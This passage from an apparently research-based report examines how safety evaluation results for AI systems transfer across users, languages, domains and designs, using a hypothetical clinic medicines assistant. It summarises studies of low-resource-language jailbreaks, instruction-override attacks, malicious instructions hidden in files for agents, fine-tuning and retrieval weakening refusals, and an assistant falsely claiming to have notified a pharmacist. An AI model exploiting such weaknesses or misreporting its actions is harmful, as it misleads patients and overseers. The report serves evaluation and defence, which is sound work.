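The bound also shows how much failure-free tests in A count as evidence about B. By the rule of three, n tests in A without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n in A. They support a rate below about 3W/n in B, the same as n/W failure-free tests in B would. Suppose the developers fix the fault, and the new version gets through 20,000 conversations at the general clinics without a dangerous answer. For the antenatal clinic, those count as only about 333 conversations, enough to support a rate below about 1 in 111.

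Testers can plan for reuse by sampling some groups more heavily. If half of the test conversations come from pregnant users, the largest ratio is 1.2 for the antenatal clinic and 1.98 for the general clinics. A run of 1,000 conversations without a failure then counts as about 833 for the antenatal clinic and 505 for the general clinics. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) allows this kind of sampling, even if testers change the mix as they go, provided they know the ratio for every input and it has an upper limit. Knowing the ratio is often harder than limiting it. Clinics can count pregnant patients in their records, but a company whose beta testers are enthusiasts can only guess what the public will ask.

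### Where the calculation breaks down

The pregnancy example treats everyone within a group as alike. But the antenatal clinic's other users may include many breastfeeding women, who are rare among the general clinics' other users, so the 0.1% figure may not hold for them. Differences within groups also mean that a value of W based on broad groups is usually too low, because a group's ratio is an average of the ratios for the finer inputs inside it.

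Small groups also make the estimate unreliable. If the first version's test had 1,000 conversations, about 10 would have involved pregnant users. With a true failure rate of 5%, there is a 60% chance that those 10 conversations would include no failures, and reweighting cannot reveal a hazard that the test missed.

If B has inputs that A never had, testers can add their share to the bound as though all of them failed. With 2% new inputs, the bound becomes W · F_A + 2%, which is too high to be useful for a target of 1 in 1,000 but shows that the team should test the new inputs next. Even without new inputs, the ratio may have no maximum. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), a paper on multi-step reasoning, notes that this is generally true of two bell curves with equal widths and different centres. If patients' ages averaged 45 in one town and 50 in another, both with a standard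 deviation of 10, 90-year-olds would be about eight times as common in the second town and 100-year-olds about 14 times. The paper replaces the multiplier with an added term for the difference in average loss, but someone still has to estimate that term independently.

The most serious problem is a change in which outcomes are right for the same inputs. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they seem likely to be right. When 30% of requests were outside the system's scope, a policy set for a different mix of requests had a precision of 0.753. Exact reweighting raised this to 0.935, but the system then accepted only 45.5% of requests. When the mix of inputs stayed the same but the right outcomes changed, the weights contained no information about the change. Detecting it required new labelled data, and at the more severe level tested, recalibrating on such data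 made the system decline every request.

A reweighted prediction can be poor even if f has not changed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines automated graders, lists three other possible causes: inputs missing from the original data, wrongly estimated ratios, and errors from a small sample or from how the method was fitted.

Graders may not transfer either. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that a grader calibrated on one system can be biased on another, even if both receive identical prompts, because the second may write longer responses or use a style the grader scores more highly. The paper tests for this by comparing the grader's calibrated scores with trusted labels for the new system. If the average error is not zero, the evaluator should recalibrate the grader or make no claim about the system's level of performance.

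### Knowing why two contexts differ

Reweighting requires choosing which differences to adjust for. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, show that researchers cannot make this choice from data alone. They call a result transportable if researchers can use experiments in the old population and observations of the new one to calculate what the result would be in the new population.

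In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the answer is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

where do(x) means that everyone receives treatment x, y is the outcome, z is age, and the asterisk marks New York. This is reweighting by age. Now suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead, which has no effect on the outcome but varies with age. If New Yorkers differ in skill only because they learn languages younger, no adjustment is needed. If they differ because they are older, the Los Angeles result does need adjusting. The recorded data can be the same in both cases.

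The same problem could arise with the medicines assistant. Suppose 10% of messages at the general clinics contain spelling mistakes, and the assistant fails on 1% of these and 0.1% of the rest, or 0.19% overall. In a new town, 30% of messages contain mistakes, so reweighting by spelling predicts a failure rate of 0.37%. That prediction is right if the assistant fails because it misreads misspelt medicine names. But the cause could instead be the number of medicines, if the people who misspell words at the first clinics are mostly older patients who take many. In that case, if the new town's patients spell worse but take no more medicines than the first clinics' patients, the rate stays at 0.19%. The team could test whether spelling is the cause by correcting it in a sample of failed messages and running them again.

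Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge in a selection diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an extra marker points to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that its mechanism is the same in both. Rules of calculation then determine whether the result can be transported and what has to be measured in the new population. If every variable has a marker, nothing carries over from the old experiment.

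The method is especially useful for finding the one link that needs a new measurement. The clinics earlier estimated that half of the patients who receive a dangerous answer act on it unchecked, and that one in 50 of those comes to serious harm. Suppose some rural clinics have the same mix of patients and questions but no pharmacist phone line. The team can keep its results on dangerous answers and its one-in-50 estimate, and measure only the share of patients who act unchecked. If that share is 80%, 16 in 1,000 dangerous answers end in serious harm, compared with 10 in 1,000 at the original clinics. This assumes that the rural patients who act unchecked are no frailer than those who did so at the original clinics.

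The team has to bring the causal knowledge itself, and possibly nobody knows why a language model fails on particular questions. But drawing the diagram requires the team to state its assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers readily list threats to generalisation but rarely state the assumptions that would justify generalising, partly because explicit assumptions attract criticism.

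### From adults to children

Drug regulators have long faced a version of this problem. Testing every medicine fully in children would expose many of them to unnecessary trials, but medicines can act differently in children than in adults. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024) sets out an approach agreed through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug regulation across countries. The agency put the guideline into effect in January 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration has adopted it as final guidance under the title *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation*.

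A drug developer first compares the disease, the drug's action in the body, and the response to treatment in adults and children, then identifies gaps in knowledge and designs studies to fill them. The guideline treats similarity as a continuum and drops the old categories of full, partial and no extrapolation. Most causes of heart failure differ between adults and children, but heart failure due to dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, is similar enough for adult evidence to count. A drug that acts only on a receptor that babies lack for their first six months should have no effect at that age, even if it works well in adults.

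If a disease and the expected response to a drug are very similar in children and adults, the developer may need to show only that a children's dose produces the same blood concentration as an effective adult dose. This is a bridging test, a small study in the new context that checks the assumption behind reusing the adult evidence. It replaces a much larger trial because existing evidence already supports the rest of the argument.

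Until fairly recently, regulators generally considered it unacceptable to extrapolate safety. The guideline now allows it, with extra caution for harms that cannot appear in adults, such as slower growth in children who take corticosteroids. It also discourages arbitrary sizes for safety datasets and asks for a clinical justification of the size, based on gaps in the evidence. In the antenatal clinic, the comparable harm is injury to an unborn baby, which the general clinics' graders may never have looked for.

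The precedent from pharmacology supports reusing some evidence across contexts. But pharmacologists often know how a drug works and how organs mature, while AI evaluators seldom understand a model that well, so they will probably need more bridging tests.

### The dispute over personnel tests

The opposite mistake is to assume that every new context needs its own study. From about 1925 into the 1970s, industrial psychologists believed in "situational specificity", the idea that a hiring test might predict performance in one workplace but not in another, even for apparently identical jobs. *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology* (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011) describes how employers therefore paid for a local study in each setting. These studies measured a test's validity as the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance, a narrower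 meaning than the term has elsewhere in this report.

In 1977, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter proposed that much of the variation between workplaces was a statistical artifact. The standard error of a correlation r among N people is roughly (1 − r²) / √(N − 1). If the true correlation is 0.20 everywhere, a study of 30 people has a standard error of 0.18, so its result could easily fall anywhere from −0.15 to 0.55. Employers with small studies would therefore see large differences between workplaces even though none existed.

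DeGeest and Schmidt describe 16 studies of a clerical test, with 30 to 323 people in each. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.39, and only half were statistically significant. Sampling error accounted for 98% of the variation. In *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*, Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993) found that sampling error and other artefacts accounted for an average of 70% of the variation across a large database of such studies, or 82% with improved methods. They argued that other artefacts they could not correct for probably explained most of the rest. They also cited two earlier studies in which results from repeated tests in a single setting varied about as much as results from different settings usually do.

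Schmidt was a leading party to this dispute, but he and DeGeest acknowledge that for many other predictors, including interviews and personality measures, variation remained after correction. Even tests of general cognitive ability predicted performance much better in the most mentally demanding jobs (a correlation of 0.74) than in unskilled ones (0.39). The findings contradict the claim that unknown differences between similar workplaces made each one a special case, but they don't show that context never matters.

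The same illusion can arise with AI. Suppose ten clinics each test 300 conversations with an assistant that fails 1% of the time everywhere. Each clinic should expect three failures, but the actual counts might be 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 6. The clinic with none may credit its careful patients, and those with six may blame theirs. Chance alone would produce at least this much spread about a quarter of the time, according to a chi-squared test. Pooling the results gives 30 failures in 3,000 conversations, which is a better estimate of each clinic's failure rate than its own 300 conversations provide.

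Small studies can also hide real differences. A clinic with a true failure rate of 2% would record three or fewer failures about 15% of the time. Pooling is also better suited to an employer, who mainly wants a test that works well on average, than to a clinic that has to protect a small group of high-risk patients. The personnel studies are evidence against routinely testing similar sites with small local samples, but not against testing the antenatal clinic, because pregnancy is a known difference that could plausibly lead to harm.

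### Choosing reuse, a bridging test or a fresh evaluation

A team can choose as follows:

1. Describe both contexts in the same form and list every difference, including differences in the system, the harms and what people do with the output.
2. For each difference, state how it could change the chance of harm, and what evidence suggests that it does or doesn't.
3. Estimate the largest ratio W and the share of inputs that are new, using groups as fine as the data allow.
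4. Reuse the evidence if n/W meets the number of tests required, the new inputs are negligible, and no plausible route to greater harm remains untested.
5. Run a bridging test if a few identifiable gaps remain. Run a fresh evaluation if the gaps are many or poorly understood, or if W leaves too little of the old evidence.

If the missing evidence is only a matter of numbers, a bridging test can top up the old one. Suppose B's failure rate is p, the limit that the team wants to rule out. The chance of n_A clean tests in A and n_B in B is then at most about

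e^(−p(n_A/W + n_B))

so the two tests add up to n_A/W + n_B. The clinics' limit was one dangerous answer in 5,200 conversations, which calls for about 15,600 clean tests. Here is what their 20,000 would contribute at four new sites.

| New site | Main difference | Worth of the 20,000 tests | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics in the next town | No input more than 1.2 times as common | 16,700 | Reuse |
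| Clinics with older patients | Some inputs up to twice as common | 10,000 | Bridging test of 5,600 conversations |
| Rural clinics | Same inputs, but no pharmacist phone line | 20,000 | Observe how many patients act unchecked; at 80%, the requirement rises to 25,000, so test 5,000 more |
| Antenatal clinic | Pregnant users 60 times as common, and new harms | At most 333 | Fresh evaluation |

The team also has to retest its graders on answers that experts know to be dangerous, to check that the graders recognise the new harms. For the antenatal clinic, these should include answers that are safe for the mother but dangerous for the baby.

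Even when a new evaluation is necessary, a small test should come first. If the assistant still failed 5% of pregnant users, 59 conversations with them would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure, and the clinic could send the system back before paying for thousands more. The team should decide in advance which results would end the reuse of old evidence. Otherwise, it may be tempted to dismiss a failure in the bridging test as bad luck and keep relying on the 20,000 conversations that went well.

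## How measured safety changes with users, language, domain and system design

When the clinics reweight old results for a new site, they assume that a given input is as likely to lead to a dangerous answer there as it was before. Several research teams have tested such assumptions by changing one part of a context and measuring safety again. Measured safety often fell, sometimes sharply. Other results stayed almost the same, and these are just as useful to the clinics because they suggest which tests the team could skip.

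### Users

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked in *Safe for Whom?* whether the same answer is equally safe for different people. They used Reddit posts to write 48 questions that anyone might ask about health or personal finance, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little support from others.

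Another language model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once with no information about the client and once with the client's profile. Answers that scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. For clients of medium vulnerability, scores dropped by about a point for the health answers and hardly changed for the financial answers. For clients of low vulnerability, scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

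The same answers were rated both times, so the whole difference in ratings comes from who reads them. "See your doctor if it gets worse" is safer advice for a patient who has a doctor and a car than for one who has neither.

In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could close this gap by mentioning their circumstances. They added one, three or five facts about the client to each question, so that the models could adapt their answers. Five facts raised the score for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating made without a profile. It made no significant difference whether the facts were those professionals considered most relevant or those users said they would be most likely to mention. But the two lists overlapped heavily (for health, an average of 4.5 of the top five facts were the same), so the experiment was unlikely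 to detect a difference.

The main weakness is the judge model, because nobody compared its ratings with those of doctors or financial advisers. It might mark down any answer after reading about someone's hardships. Adding the profiles of low-vulnerability clients did not lower the scores, which eases this concern somewhat. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, because it appeared with all three models and in both fields. For the clinics, this means pharmacists should grade each answer with a patient's profile in hand, even if the assistant never sees that profile.

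### Language

In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and sent them to GPT-4. It complied with 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with under 1% in English. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) describes XSafety, a benchmark in ten languages on which models were also much less safe outside English. Changing the prompt reduced ChatGPT's unsafe answers to non-English questions by 42%.

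More recently measured gaps between languages are smaller. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 75 harmful requests. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. By the rule of three, zero failures in 75 requests is compatible with an English failure rate of up to about 4%, so the true gap could be much narrower than 9 points. It is unlikely to be zero, because a model with a 9.3% failure rate would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of handling 75 independent requests without a failure.

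*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger comparison run by government AI safety institutes from several countries. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, including Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions, and human graders at each institute judged whether the answers were acceptable.

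On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within about 10–15% of English. Safety depends on the failures, and a gap of this size can double the failure rate. For example, if a model's answers are acceptable 90% of the time in English and 80% in Korean, it fails 10% of the time in English and 20% in Korean.

Results also differed by type of harm, which the averages don't show. Attempts to override instructions succeeded most often, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in other languages. One scored about 8 points lower in English than in the best of those languages, and the other about 14 points lower. A team that tested privacy only in another language could therefore overestimate how safe the model is in English.

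The reliability of automated grading also varied by language. A language model that graded the same answers disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of them in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. They disagreed most often when the model accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. If the clinics check their automated grader only in English, they will not know how many dangerous answers it misses in Spanish.

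Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. They used one run per language and few annotators, and some translated prompts still referred to people and places from another culture.

### From conversation to action

The institutes' next exercise, reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested two models as agents that could act using tools. Each model was tested on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In some, the user asked for something harmful. Others were harmless but included a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or a detail that called for care. The average pass rates were about 46% and 23%, far below those in the conversational exercise.

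The whole drop cannot be attributed to the tools, because the two exercises used different models and tasks, as Seah and colleagues point out, and also defined success differently. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using the tools incorrectly, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks ended in failures of execution. Other agents avoided harm by accident, because they copied a hidden malicious instruction as ordinary text without recognising it as an instruction. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence, as AgentHarm's scores do.

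The small advantage of English appeared for one model but not the other, and no language was consistently safer across the types of task. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% can vary by about 8 points in either direction by chance, so many of the differences between languages may not be real.

Language-model judges also did worse at grading agents than at grading conversations. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human graders on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. Part of the difficulty was identifying the task. In one case, the judges classified a transfer of money from stolen accounts as harmless.

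These results may be out of date. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined the network's joint exercises, dated this one to July 2025 and found none after it.

### Domain

Many products use a filter, a separate model that flags unsafe inputs or outputs. Developers usually train filters on general hazards such as violence and hate speech. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such filters also work in finance, where the risks include leaks of confidential information, market manipulation and improper investment advice. The team, from the financial data company Bloomberg, collected 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs from four events at which people tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. Annotators labelled 5,898 of the inputs and 772 of the outputs as unsafe.

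| Filter | Unsafe inputs caught | Unsafe outputs caught | Ordinary questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 1% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 12% | 0.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 11% | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 2% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma, told about the financial risks | 35% | 25% | 32.8% |

The last column comes from 649 ordinary business questions. Describing the financial risks in ShieldGemma's instructions helped it catch more of them, but it then flagged a third of the ordinary questions, too many for any business to use it. The same change barely improved Llama Guard 3, which caught 23% of unsafe inputs and wrongly flagged 5.2% of ordinary questions.

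Much of this failure is unsurprising, because training a filter to detect threats of violence does not teach it to recognise inside information about a merger. Hazards the filters were built for, such as weapons, self-harm and hate, are a fairer test. On their developers' own test data, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and AEGIS had F1 scores of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.76. On the closest category in Bloomberg's data, they scored 0.34, 0.55 and 0.58.

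Gehrmann and colleagues conclude that the filters do not generalise to finance even for familiar hazards. The result supports this, but the change of domain may not explain the whole drop. Definitions of the category vary somewhat, and people trying to defeat a system wrote the examples, so the examples are probably harder than the developers' test data. The clinics face the same uncertainty with their urgent-symptom filter. To resolve it, they would have to test the filter on messages from their own patients, who may write "my chest feels funny" instead of the textbook term "angina".

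### Retrieval and fine-tuning

The medicines assistant looks up leaflets before it answers, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the user's question. One might expect this to make a model safer, since its answers can rest on trusted documents.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), another Bloomberg study, tested this on 11 models. The researchers asked each model 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Eight of the models became markedly less safe with the documents. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and it gave unsafe answers in all 16 risk categories, up from seven.

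Dangerous documents explain only a small part of this increase. Two language models judged all five paragraphs safe in 94.7% of cases. Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers in 7.9% of those cases, compared with 31.5% when at least one paragraph was unsafe. Because cases with only safe paragraphs were much more common, they account for about 7.5 points of the overall 9.2%, or roughly four in five unsafe answers. In some of these answers, the model put harmless information to a harmful use. In others, it added dangerous details from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents.

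A later experiment, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), separates these explanations more cleanly by controlling which documents the models receive instead of leaving the choice to a search engine. It tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document that contained the answer, documents on the same topic but without the answer, and documents on unrelated, harmless topics.

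All five models gave harmful answers most often when a document contained the answer. Documents on the same topic that lacked the answer made Qwen-2.5-7B clearly less safe and Phi-4 slightly less safe, while Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful answers no more often than they did without documents. Unrelated documents made every model safer, so longer input alone did not make the models less safe.

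The 2026 results therefore only partly support the finding that safe documents make models unsafe. The two studies used different models and questions, and the checkers may have missed partial answers in some of the paragraphs that An and colleagues counted as safe. Neither study tested a full product with its own filters and safety instructions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also excluded medical advice from their benchmark, and left out commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. The results cannot be used to predict how the leaflets will affect the medicines assistant's advice.

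Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the model itself. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that it can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. After they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a common set of ordinary instructions, its rate of harmful answers to their test requests rose from under 1% to about 16%. That model is now old, and the size of the effect could be quite different for a current one. But if a clinic fine-tunes a model on its pharmacists' past replies, the developer's refusal scores may no longer hold.

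### One agent or several

A company may also replace one agent with a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine that ran on the same model. One agent in the team divided up the work, and the other eight wrote code. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the experiment measured which goal the agents gave up.

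The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The test data contained 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's program missed about 16 more on average. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

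More capable models did not always form less safe teams. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most of the others. A developer therefore cannot estimate a team's safety from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

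Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Across the five models, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 when the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The adjustment depends on labels from a language model that knew how each run had ended, which might have influenced the labels. The explanation also worked less well for the news recommender.

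The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, and having the coordinating agent write a safety specification for the others, brought the teams back to about the single agent's level on the sepsis task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't do so reliably. However, all the models came from Anthropic, and the tasks forced a sharper conflict between safety and business goals than would arise in many products.

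*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator acting for all users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The study used 77 scenarios across four settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Qwen series.

In one setting, urgent patients contacted a fully booked clinic. Success meant finding an urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooking the routine patient who lost that slot. When the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 92.6% of the time as a coordinator and 56.9% as a team. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the figures were 96.8% and 92.8%. For this model, the harm from splitting up the work therefore depended on how the information arrived. Claude Opus 5, however, had a gap of 12 to 14 points between coordinator and team in both conditions.

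Remedies did not transfer well between settings. Adding a lead agent helped teams that shared a computing budget, but where personal assistants placed group orders and bookings, letting only a lead agent check out did no better than rerunning the failed scenarios. The assistants often checked out before another agent's message had reached them. Blocking checkout until an assistant had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% for a plain rerun.

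Most of these scores measure how well the group's needs are met, and only some failures, such as leaving an urgent patient without an appointment, are harms. Still, a company that gives each patient a separate agent should test the agents together, because they could fail as a group even if each passes its own test.

### From one hospital to another

A move to a new site can change the patients, the staff and the records at once. A well-known example in medical AI is the Epic sepsis model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Epic, the health records company that developed it, had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, and guessing would achieve 0.5. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays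 at the University of Michigan and found an area of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

The two evaluations may have defined sepsis differently, in which case the move to a new site explains only part of the drop. In general, testing a system at a new site can show that it performs badly there, but cannot identify the cause when several things have changed together. The Epic model was also a much simpler kind of AI than a language model, so its numbers can't be used to estimate how far a chatbot's performance would fall.

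### What carried over

Relative results often changed less than absolute ones. Retrieval made most of the 11 models in Bloomberg's study less safe but largely preserved their order from safest to least safe, with a rank correlation of about 0.83 between the rankings with and without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the safest without documents, was the safest with them. The main exception was Gemma-7B, which moved up the ranking because it was poor at finding answers in documents and so refused many questions, including 22% of harmless ones.

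Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a similar pattern with one larger exception. Of their five models, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B were the two safest both with and without documents. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from third without documents to last when a document contained the answer. The clinics could reasonably use a test without documents to shortlist models, but they would need to test the finalists with the leaflets connected.

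An and colleagues also developed adversarial prompts that reliably defeated Llama-3-8B's safeguards without retrieval, but most of them stopped working once the system added retrieved documents. A team that tested its finished product only with known attacks on the bare model could therefore wrongly conclude that the product was secure.

A few changes made little difference. In the exercise with agents, South Korea's institute varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on pass rates between 0 and 1. In the multilingual exercise, Canadian graders found answers in Cantonese unacceptable about as often as answers in English, although the graders tested only privacy and intellectual property. In Bloomberg's financial data, general filters on default settings still had a low rate of false alarms but missed most of the risks, so a low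 rate of false alarms is not evidence that a filter still works in a new domain.

Researchers have also tried to predict results on new tasks without running them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated test questions on 18 scales, which describe how much of various abilities and kinds of knowledge each question requires. They used a model's past results to build an ability profile, which shows the level of demand the model can usually meet on each scale. Comparing a new question's ratings with the profile gives an estimate of the chance of a correct answer. In tests with 15 models and 63 tasks, this method predicted results better than methods that did not use the scales, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

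A profile of this kind might tell the clinics which dose calculations a model is likely to get wrong. But it predicts whether answers are correct, and most of the changes described above affected other things, such as whether a model refused, whether an agent took responsibility, or who was reading. The method would need separate tests against safety outcomes before anyone relied on it for a safety claim.

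The sizes of the effects in the following table cannot be compared because each study used its own scale. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists this lack of comparability as an open problem for tests of whole systems and calls for shared reporting standards.

| What changed | Observed effect | What carried over | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the user | Ratings fell from about 5 to 3 out of 7 for highly vulnerable people | Ratings for people of low vulnerability | Moderate for the direction, weak for the size: three models, but no check of the AI judge against experts |
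| Language, in conversation | Somewhat more failures outside English, and many more for attempts to override instructions | Every language within about 10–15% of English; privacy was better outside English | Moderate: ten languages and human graders, but two older models and single runs |
| Conversation to agents with tools | Much lower pass rates | No clear effect of temperature | Weak: models, tasks and scoring all changed |
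| Domain of a safety filter | Filters missed at least 78% of unsafe financial inputs at default settings | Few false alarms at default settings | Strong for the missed financial risks, moderate for familiar hazards |
| Adding retrieved documents | Eight of 11 models became markedly less safe | Most of the safety ranking | Strong when documents contain the harmful answer, mixed when they do not |
| Fine-tuning on harmless examples | Harmful answers rose from under 1% to about 16% in one model | Not measured here | Moderate for 2023 models, weak for current ones |
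| One agent to a team with a shared goal | Between 1 and 59 points fewer sepsis cases caught | Nearly all of the safety score for some models on some tasks | Moderate: repeated runs, but one developer's models and forced conflicts |
| One coordinator to an agent per user | Worse group outcomes in all four settings | Most of the success rate for some models when patients gave all the facts at once | Moderate: several developers' models, but simulated settings |
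| Hospital | Area under the curve of 0.63, against a reported 0.76–0.83 | Some ability to rank patients by risk | Strong for that hospital, weak as a guide to language models |

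## Testing the deployed system with the people who use it

Most of the experiments on language, retrieval and teams of agents had no real users. Researchers wrote the questions, and people or other models graded the answers. The clinics' project team can use the results to decide which conditions to vary, but it still has to find out what its own assistant does in the app and what patients do with the answers.

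### Reproducing the system

The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices proposes evaluating the "final user-facing device" rather than the model alone. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency also doubts that the usual method of extensively testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs is practical when the range of both is so large. If testers can cover only a small part of that range, it matters more that their tests resemble real use.

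The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to isolate the test environment so that tests do not affect live services, and to reproduce each connected tool's output faithfully. These aims can conflict. If the medicines assistant could book calls from a pharmacist, real bookings made during testing would take appointments away from patients, but a dummy booking tool that always succeeded would not show what the assistant does when the diary is full. The dummy tool should therefore also report a full diary, garbled replies and error messages about as often as the real tool does.

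Test questions should match the task. The institute's example is a medical documentation system, which evaluators should test on summaries of real consultations rather than multiple-choice questions. If real examples are scarce, evaluators can write variations on a small set of good ones, then have experts check the variations and compare them with user logs. These variations widen coverage but provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

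Graders need to see more than the final answer. If the assistant writes "I've told your pharmacist about this reaction" but has sent nothing, a grader who reads only the conversation will pass it. The institute recommends checking that an agent did what it claims to have done. A fixed rule can check whether the assistant sent a message, but a person or a carefully tested language model is needed to judge whether the advice was clear.

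Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired specialist testing firms with companies that use generative AI, led to similar advice. The AI Verify Foundation, which ran the pilot, reports that nobody had the right test data, so people and AI had to create realistic, hostile and unusual cases. It also recommends checking the system's intermediate steps. For example, a wrong answer about ibuprofen could come from an outdated medicines list, a search that found the wrong leaflet, or a model that failed to use the right one, and each fault needs a different fix.

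AIQURIS, one of the testing firms, said that deciding which tests to run and how to interpret the results was harder than running them. PwC found that businesses replacing internal processes needed outputs that were accurate and also met their own, often subjective, standards. Guardrails AI, another firm, noted that companies have to define good behaviour as carefully as bad. These are the opinions of firms that sell testing, although one of them, PRISM Eval, complained that testing costs too much and is too complex for smaller companies.

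### What happens when the public uses a model

Testing an exact copy of the system still leaves out the patient who would use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference the user makes. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten invented medical scenarios. Participants had to name the relevant conditions and choose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

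The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly search engines and trusted websites. They collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024. They also tested the models alone and with another language model simulating the patient.

| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
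|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Language models playing patients, with the models' help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Members of the public, with the models' help | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with AI help, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, far less often than when they had the whole scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left important facts out of their first message, and only seven of those added symptoms later. Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers, so the users' choices were hardly more accurate than the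 full list.

Some of the failures came from the models. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

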